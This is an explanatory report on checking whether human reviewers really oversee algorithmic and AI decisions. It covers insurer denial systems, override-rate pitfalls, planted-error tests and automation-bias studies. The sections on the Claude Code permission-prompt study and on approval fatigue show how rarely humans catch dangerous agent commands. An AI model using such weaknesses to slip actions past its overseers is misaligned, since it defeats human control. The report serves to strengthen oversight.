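In Poland, an independent check of the job centres' profiling tool matters more than how often staff agreed with it, because even a low override rate would have been no evidence that the profiles were right. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, a review of digital rights around the world, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second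 and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in the third profile had less chance of getting help, and that in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, examined the method and found unreliable data, a misapplied psychometric model and a formula that followed the designers' prior assumptions instead of the results.

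### Review times of seconds and minutes

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it and flags claims that don't match. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches. PxDx is a simple matching rule, not modern AI, but the doctors' signatures raise the same question about who decided.

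The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors, using a company system, denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor described denying 50 claims in ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

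Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, however easy the case. If the records are accurate, they are about as clear a sign of passive reviewers as a log can provide. They don't show that the denials were wrong, and the former executive who developed PxDx said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

Review times of several minutes are harder to judge. Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer approves an expensive treatment in advance, and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. These figures come from a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Medical directors complained to a colleague that they could not do such cases properly in four minutes. Four minutes may be plenty for a standard request but far too little for a patient with several illnesses, so an average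 across both is of little use.

A supervisor learns more by checking whether review time changes with the case. Someone who reads the files will usually spend longer on thirty pages than on two, and longer still when the notes contradict the AI. If a reviewer spends 90 seconds on every file, she is probably reading none of them closely. This check can still mislead, because an experienced reviewer may know at a glance which page matters, and a file may stay open while its reader is away. Once managers start to question quick reviewers, review times will rise whether or not anyone reads more.

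### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages care after a hospital stay for patients on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million earlier patients and predicts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. Case managers collected the medical records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more days or an end to payment. A company doctor made the final decision.

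Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents about this arrangement in 2023, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their stories. In 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined prediction of 100 days had to stay for fewer than 101 days in total. Former staff said they could be disciplined for missing the target, and one said naviHealth had fired her partly for missing it. UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to refuse care. It said that medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that the target was only one of several performance measures.

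Staff under such a target will mostly record agreement with the algorithm, whatever they think of it. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that most requests for more days failed, and that people did not always dare to make them. An override log doesn't include requests that nobody made. Extra days also counted against the case manager under the target, while early departures didn't.

naviHealth's records do contain something that most lack, namely the recommendation of a second person who knew the patient. A supervisor could take the cases in which a case manager asked for more days than the algorithm had predicted and count how often the doctor sided with the algorithm. The case manager had already seen the prediction, so hers was no independent first judgement, but a doctor who almost always sided with the algorithm against her would deserve a closer look. In 2021 staff complained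 about a doctor who repeatedly overturned their recommendations, and a supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said that it was not aware of the complaint and that it trains its doctors to read all the documents.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients have sued both insurers, and neither case has reached trial. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth are about contracts. The company's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the patients argue that an algorithm made them. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over much of what a supervisor would want to see, including documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it appraises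 and pays the staff who recommend care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the source code. The company disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later.

The court also ordered UnitedHealth to produce policy documents from as far back as January 2017, although the company says it did not use nH Predict until July 2019. The court reasoned that changes in incentives, discipline or denials after the tool arrived could be evidence of what the tool did. It cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

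In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the same court gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue as a class, on behalf of everyone affected, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court gave the patients more time for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

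The Cigna case is at a similar stage in California. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to approve a class of three million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a class action on nearly the same facts as UnitedHealth.

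### When rejecting costs more than accepting

The design of the form can also keep overrides down. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool, which makes recommendations about immigration cases, reportedly requires officials to give a written reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one.

Suppose a reviewer values correcting a wrong output at ten minutes of her time, and considers changing a right one an equal loss. If accepting and overriding each take one click, she should override whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If an override also requires a written reason that takes four minutes, she should override only when she is at least 70% sure the output is wrong. At 70%, the expected gain is seven minutes and the expected loss is three, a difference equal to the four minutes she spends writing. The log will therefore record acceptances for outputs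 that she thinks are probably wrong but is less than 70% sure about.

Writing a reason for an override puts the reviewer's name to a judgement that somebody may later criticise, whereas after a wrong acceptance she can say that she followed the system. She also has less reason to read the file, because less of what she might find there would change her decision.

Requiring written reasons for overrides makes people think and gives a supervisor something to check. But it also makes overriding more work than accepting, so the override rate partly reflects the paperwork, and a supervisor can't fairly compare it with the rate in an office that doesn't require reasons. Asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances as well would reduce this effect.

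### Overrides in the right cases

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the model scores the risk that a child will end up in care at 18 or higher, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to drop it but not to investigate it. They still investigated only 66% of the labelled cases.

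De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. During this period, a technical fault fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into the model, so workers sometimes saw miscalculated scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly labelled "mandatory", compared with 66% of all cases with that label. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations mostly supported the workers' decisions. In this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, and for 15%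 of the other investigated families.

A nine-point difference is modest, and workers still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly labelled. Workers may have done better with scores that were too low because investigating a low-scoring case needed nobody's approval. The type of fault may also have helped, since workers could look up a family's real history in the county's records even when the model had a zero in its place. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that this access and the workers' experience from before the tool existed both mattered. They leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

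A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have calculated with correct inputs, though it may still have been right about the child. The workers did not ignore the score, which matters because people who ignored it would also seem to correct its errors by following the facts of the case. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of cases with a recalculated "mandatory" label, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

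From the override rate alone, a manager would know only that workers set aside a third of the mandatory labels, which could be either vigilance or disobedience. But workers overrode the tool more often when it was wrong, so their own reading of the case influenced the decision. A supervisor could see this without recording anyone's first answer, though only because the fault had accidentally created a set of known errors.

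### How few overrides are too few

Some commercial advice on AI oversight treats an override rate below 5% as a sign of rubber-stamping. No single figure can work for every system, because the right number of overrides depends on how often the AI is wrong. A careful reviewer and a random one can also have the same rate, as reviewers A and B did in the previous section. The table applies the 5% rule to three invented reviewers who each handle 1,000 yes/no cases.

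| AI errors | Reviewer's overrides | Errors remaining | Verdict of the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, all justified | 0 | Suspicious |
| 50 | 50, at random | about 95 | Acceptable |
| 200 | 60, all justified | 140 | Acceptable |

The only reviewer who left no errors is the one the rule singles out. VioGén's officers would sit exactly on the line.

Override rates are also unreliable in small samples. A reviewer whose long-run override rate is 5% has about a one in eight chance of overriding nothing in a batch of 40 cases. If 50 such reviewers each handled 40 cases a month, about six would look completely passive in any given month, and most of them would be different people the next month.

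To judge an override rate, a supervisor needs an estimate of the AI's error rate that doesn't come from the reviewers. The most direct way to get one is to have experienced colleagues decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. If they find the AI wrong in 8% of cases and the reviewers override 1%, the reviewers are missing at least seven eighths of the errors. If they find it wrong in 1%, a 1% override rate may be right, but the supervisor can confirm that only by checking whether the overridden cases are the ones the AI got wrong.

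Changes in the override rate also need comparing with the AI's error rate. An override rate that falls from 10% to 3% over a year may mean that the developer has improved the model, that the office has sent its difficult cases elsewhere, or that reviewers have stopped looking. Repeating the blind check every few months distinguishes a better model from inattentive reviewers. If the AI's error rate hasn't changed but overrides have fallen, the reviewers' behavior has changed, unless the cases now contain fewer clues to the AI's errors. A fall within a single shift is easier to interpret because the model stays the same, provided the afternoon's cases are no easier than the morning's.

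If the office assigns cases at random, two handlers should override at similar rates over a few thousand claims. A large gap means that at least one of them has a poorly placed threshold or isn't reading the claims, though the rates don't show which one. If the office lets people choose their cases, or sends the hard ones to senior staff, the gap may only reflect differences in their cases.

### Defects found after approval

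Some errors come to light after the reviewer has approved them, when a patient appeals or a bug appears in finished software. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal corrected an error, at least about one refusal in ten was wrong. When patients appealed refusals of nursing-home stays that naviHealth had processed, insurers reversed 97% of them.

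The widely repeated claim that UnitedHealth's algorithm has a "90% error rate" misreads a figure from the patients' complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, appeals have shown about 0.18% of all denials to be wrong, and nobody has tested the 99.8% that were not appealed. Patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, which would make 90% far too high for the rest. But some patients with strong cases may have been too sick to appeal.

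A reviewer's mistakes can stay hidden when the people they harm don't complain. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. One patient who did, himself a doctor, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to get a $350 blood test paid for. Appeals also reveal only wrongful denials, since a patient whose claim the insurer wrongly paid has no reason to object.

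In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies track the errors that human reviewers miss in AI-written research and code. They call this measure oversight effectiveness retrospectives and consider it the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend. They also note that there is little data so far on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

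Tracing a defect starts with its approval record, which shows who approved the output, when, how long they took and what was on their screen. In software, a company can follow a bug back to the AI-written change that introduced it and the developer who accepted that change. The company then has to ask whether an attentive person could have caught the bug. People who already know about it will tend to think so. A fairer test is to mix the faulty case with sound ones and give the batch to a colleague who doesn't know which is which. If the colleague also misses the error, the problem is probably the information available and not the reviewer's attention.

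Traced defects also give an upper limit on the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer rejected 12 wrong outputs and accepted 2,000 others, 8 of which later turned out to be wrong. She caught 12 of 20 known errors, or 60%, but the real figure is lower if other errors never surfaced. If a random check of 200 accepted cases then finds 4 errors, that suggests about 40 among all 2,000 and a catch rate of 12 in 52, or 23%. Because the check found only 4 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so a supervisor needs a much larger sample to judge one person.

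### What happens when overrides become a target

An insurer applying the 5% rule might require every handler to override at least 5% of the AI's recommendations. A handler with 1,000 claims then needs 50 overrides. If the AI has made 20 errors and she finds 10 of them, she has to override 40 more claims. If the AI was right on all 40, she finishes with 50 errors, 10 that she missed and 40 that she introduced, whereas accepting every recommendation would have left 20.

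Most people would find a less harmful way to comply. A handler can raise a payment by €5, or reject a recommendation that a colleague will restore the following week. A developer reviewing AI-written code can ask for a different variable name. The handler's override rate reaches 5%, but it no longer shows the supervisor whatever it used to show about her.

The insurer could count only the overrides that a second reader upholds. Handlers would then override only obvious errors and let the doubtful ones through, which raises their threshold for overriding, as a compulsory written reason does. Keeping the rate out of appraisals avoids most of this, though staff may still guess what managers want. If an organisation already has a target, its logs may show signs of people working to it, such as overrides that bunch in the last days of the month, fall mostly on the cheapest claims, or stop as soon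 as the handler reaches the quota.

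## Testing reviewers with cases known to be wrong

In Allegheny County, a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and researchers could see which ones the workers had set aside. A supervisor can set up the same test on purpose by planting a few AI outputs that they know to be wrong among the real ones. The share of these planted errors that a reviewer stops directly measures her catch rate.

Ordinary records give only an upper limit or a rough estimate of the share of wrong outputs a reviewer catches, because nobody knows how many she accepted. A supervisor who plants errors knows how many there are, but the reviewer may not treat planted errors as she treats real ones.

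### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, BI-RADS, by how suspicious the image looks. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

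| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the mammograms were equally hard, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would score about the same in both columns. The right-hand column probably slightly understates how often radiologists caught a wrong suggestion, because those who rejected it but picked another wrong category were counted as incorrect. Even so, very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

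In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these numbers to practice. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than the systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the reading. Radiologists might do worse with a real system, because rare errors are harder to look out for than frequent ones, but they might also look more carefully when the patient is real.

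It is also uncertain how much experience protects reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers at each level, the result is consistent with a large benefit from experience but can't establish one, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were clearly not immune to automation bias.

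Software can also miss findings. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when reading alone and 39% with the AI. A reviewer who checks only the places the software marks could reject every false mark and still miss all of these cancers, so a supervisor needs to test reviewers with missed findings as well as false marks.

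Working alone, these readers found 71% of the cancers in question and missed 29%. With the AI they missed 61%, so a supervisor who blamed the AI for every miss would be wrong about nearly half of them. Reviewers may also miss a planted error because the case is hard. To find out, the supervisor has to give the same cases to people who work without the AI.

Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's normal suggestions on six written cases, and the others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six. The physicians who got the errors reasoned less accurately. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about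 as much when they were told it came from a human expert. A reviewer who catches few errors may therefore defer to advisers in general, and switching off the AI would not fix that.

### Errors that affect every case

A planted error usually concerns a single case, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) the AI's error affected every case. In two experiments, 223 physicians recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented illness, Lyndsay syndrome, using a drug still under development. The AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the rest not very sensitive, but the drug worked equally well for everybody. After each decision the physician learned whether the patient had recovered, so anyone who kept count could discover that the labels did not predict how well the drug worked.

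In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates, but physicians gave an average of 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 68 and 47 when the correct rating was 0.

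Physicians who followed the labels saw less of the evidence that the labels were wrong. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. But this explains only part of the result. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 11 of the 30 "not very sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and could have seen that the treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, so some of the error has nothing to do with AI. The AI accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups, which differed only in their labels.

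Vinas and colleagues concede that following the label may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients or the disease, had not been told whether the AI had passed any tests, and were trained to follow established classifications. But the physicians then misjudged the drug itself, even with the recovery results in front of them. In the first experiment, their opinion of the AI's reliability did not detectably affect how often they gave the drug.

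Discrimination is an error of this kind, because each decision can look reasonable even when the pattern is not. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop it. The study had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the people they picked had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured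 men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals how their AI treated gender and nationality.

In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI in 55% of cases, whether they had the fair AI or the generic one. Choosing between two applicants at random would have matched the AI half the time. An override rate of 45% would satisfy a rule against rubber-stamping, but the generic AI's bias still affected their decisions. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The professionals' overrides did not target the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences.

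No single recommendation in this experiment was a known error. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance somewhat better than the fair one, so it was "wrong" only by a standard of fairness. To test for this kind of error, a supervisor could give a recruiter pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, have the AI recommend the man in half the pairs and the woman in the other half, and compare how often the recruiter accepts each kind of recommendation. A recruiter who accepts both equally often is following the AI, while one who accepts more of the recommendations for men is adding her own preference.

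Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair, and asked for guidance on when to override. It is unclear whether better instructions would have changed the result, since nobody had asked the professionals to look for discrimination.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have planted known cases in live work for at least twenty years. They use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was a projected image. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, she or a colleague searches the bag. A message also appears when she misses a projected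 image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

These screeners don't review an AI's output. At the airport with the most detailed published figures, the X-ray machines made no suggestions. A supervisor testing people who review AI output would change the AI's answer instead of the case, but the arithmetic and most of the practical problems are the same.

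Airports use the method partly because real bombs are so rare that screeners' attention fades, and projected images let them see threats more often. The test therefore also changes the performance it measures. A screener who scores well when she sees a projected weapon every few dozen bags might do worse if the airport switched the system off.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the person,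 such as compulsory retraining, textbooks recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises with the number of images:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

where k is how many times as many images the longer test has. The formula matched the airport's data closely. Averaged over the four years, a reliability of 0.7 took 125 images per screener in half a year. Reaching 0.9 requires a k of about 3.9, so it took about 481, and 0.8 took 214. The average screener saw 345. By the last half-year, scores had risen so close to the maximum that the screeners barely differed, and 0.9 would have taken 728 images, which no screener saw.

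To check whether the scores reflect performance on real threats, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better on real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above another's had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone with a 90% score to find 90% of real threats. The scores are more useful for comparing people, or tracking one person over time, than for estimating how many real threats would get through.

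A programme of planted cases also depends on someone collecting the results. The US Government Accountability Office found that individual airports had not been sending complete results to the national database, so the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) could make only limited use of them for training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

### One dangerous command per tester

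Anthropic ran a planted-error test on people who approve a coding agent's commands, and published the result in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, approving or refusing its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

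The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and people who know this usually take more care. But the testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if the command had deleted every file. Developers with a month of their own work on the machine might read more closely. The study can't show which effect is larger.

Approval fatigue probably explains most of the fall from 17% to 5%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who approves everything in a second gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them. If that made careless testers more likely to see the command late, part of the fall comes from who was tested late rather than from fatigue. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to show each tester the command.

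In Claude Code's records of real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure doesn't show how many dangerous commands they catch. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users catch 13.6% of those. In 10,000 prompts, they refuse 300 commands, of which one or two are dangerous. If they caught all ten dangerous commands and otherwise behaved the same, the approval rate would still be about 97%. Supervisors can distinguish excellent review from hopeless review only by planting commands they know are dangerous and counting how many users refuse.

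Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are still judging the agent's work. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command because it arrives before any work has started and concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. Judging a command often takes technical knowledge and always interrupts her. But the 39% doesn't measure how well users catch bad plans, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad or how many bad ones users approved.

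Many commands run without a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without one. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The approval rate leaves out all of these decisions. A test that plants errors in prompts also can't assess someone who has turned prompts off, and it would be odd to consider her a more careful reviewer than someone who still clicks through them.

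Anthropic published these numbers to justify making an automated check the default in its own product. It had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, and it designed the test. The failure is so large that the test's design is unlikely to explain all of it, but an independent repeat with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing. An automated check is also not the only remedy for a low catch rate. Because users often reject plans, a company could also ask for approval less often and at points where people have something to say.

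### How many planted errors it takes

Anthropic gave 1,053 testers one planted command each, which was enough to measure the group's catch rate quite precisely. Allowing for chance, the rate for testers of this kind is between about 12% and 16%. The study shows almost nothing about any single tester, because a person who sees one planted command can only score 0% or 100%. The result would be the same if every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or if 143 people always read the prompts and the other 910 never did. Better prompts might help in the first case, but in the second a manager would do better to find out who the 143 are.

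Judging individuals takes several planted errors each. If a reviewer catches a share p of wrong outputs, the probability that she catches exactly k out of 10 is

P(k) = [10! ÷ (k! × (10 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Suppose the supervisor tests each reviewer with ten cases known to be wrong and flags everyone who catches five or fewer. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 3% chance of being flagged, and one whose true rate is 50% has about a 62% chance. In an office with 90 of the 80% reviewers and 10 of the 50% reviewers, the rule would flag about three of the better reviewers and six of the worse ones, and miss the other four. About a third of the reviewers flagged would therefore be from the better group.

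More planted errors reduce the number of poor reviewers who pass.

| Planted errors per reviewer | Flag at or below | Flagged if true catch rate is 80% | Flagged if true catch rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 62% |
| 20 | 12 | 3% | 87% |
| 30 | 19 | 3% | 95% |

If a handler reviews 1,000 claims a month, 20 claims with planted errors make up 2% of her work and take her over three hours at ten minutes each.

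A reviewer who has stopped looking altogether is much easier to find, because she catches nothing. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss three planted ones in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so three straight misses are enough for a strong suspicion. The airport needed hundreds of images because nearly all its screeners scored well, and telling 88% from 92% is far harder than telling 0% from 80%. A small programme is enough to check whether people still read the files, but a supervisor who wants to rank them for a bonus probably can't run a large enough one.

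Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the office runs the ten-error test every month, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% has a 3% chance of being flagged each time, and about a one-in-three chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Another batch of planted errors is therefore a better response to a flag than a warning letter.

Some planted errors are harder to spot than others, but the calculation treats them all as equally hard, so a reviewer who happens to get the subtle ones will look careless. Giving everyone the same errors removes this unfairness until colleagues start telling each other what they found. The supervisor also needs each reviewer's false-alarm rate, since someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. The airport's system couldn't provide a usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also stop bags for oversized bottles and laptops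 left inside.

### Objections to planting errors

The most serious objection is that reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of X-ray images with projected threats and judged that 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle when everything else in the tray lies straight.

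Screeners could thus score well by spotting bad images instead of weapons. The same three researchers tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), with 83 screeners and 600 projected images. Odd angles, which affected about one image in six, made weapons easier to find, but impossible positions did not. Without the odd angles, the airport's detection rate would have been only about one percentage point lower. The choice of bags distorted the rate much more. Detection fell by about ten points when the researchers left out uncluttered bags, which a terrorist would probably avoid.

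Screeners may also learn to recognize the stored images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each library had about 1,000 images, with every item shown from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average score rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether screeners got better at finding weapons or recognized guns they had seen before.

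If an insurer planted wrong recommendations, reviewers could spot them from similar giveaways, such as a claimant with no earlier correspondence or a mistake no model would make. The best source of planted errors is the AI's own past mistakes, collected from appeals and from blind checks of accepted cases, because invented errors test only for failures the supervisor can imagine. The blind checks also show whether the planted errors are too easy to spot. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but the checks suggest they catch 40% of real ones, the programme is measuring how well they recognise planted cases.

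Planting errors may also damage trust. Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, especially if the score affects their pay, as it does at some airports. There is little evidence on how often reviewers react this way. Telling them that some cases are planted, without saying which, removes most of the deception, and the screeners at the airport Buser studied knew about the projected images. Some reviewers may welcome the feedback, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right.

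Planted errors can also damage trust in the AI, because a reviewer who takes them for the system's own mistakes will think it worse than it is and start rejecting good outputs. Telling her straight after each planted error, as the airport system does, corrects this impression, but Buser and colleagues describe a side effect. When a screener stops a suspicious bag and the system reports that no projected image is present, she may conclude that the bag is safe, although it may hold a real weapon. They recommend keeping covert tests with real items alongside the projected images, partly so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

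Finally, a planted error may be treated as real. In April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on her X-ray machine. She pressed the button that should have revealed whether it was a test image, but according to AviationPros the button failed to respond, so she rightly alerted her supervisor. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that at least 120 flights were affected and that a hand search found nothing matching the image.

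An error that the reviewer misses is more dangerous because it goes on to the next stage as an approved decision. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the words in the prompt, so that approval had no effect. An insurer can hold back planted claims before payment. In a hospital, a false finding on a current patient's scan could lead to treatment if the step that withdraws it fails. Old scans are safer if they come from patients whose diagnosis is settled. They need new names and dates, although a radiologist may still wonder why the patient has no appointment.

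## Testing unaided skill for signs of deskilling

A reviewer who misses a planted error may never have looked at the case, or may have looked and been unable to see what was wrong. A supervisor can find out which by switching the AI off for some of the reviewer's cases and testing the reviewer's unaided skill, meaning how well the reviewer does alone. Deskilling is a loss of unaided skill after a period of working with automation.

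A test of unaided skill shows what a reviewer can do, which may differ from what she does on an ordinary day. A radiologist may read scans very well alone and still approve whatever the software marks when the queue is long. But someone who cannot do the task alone will rarely have good grounds for overruling the AI, so the test can identify a reviewer who is a weak check even though she reads every file.

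### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Before the software arrived, hospitals had a measure of skill called the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

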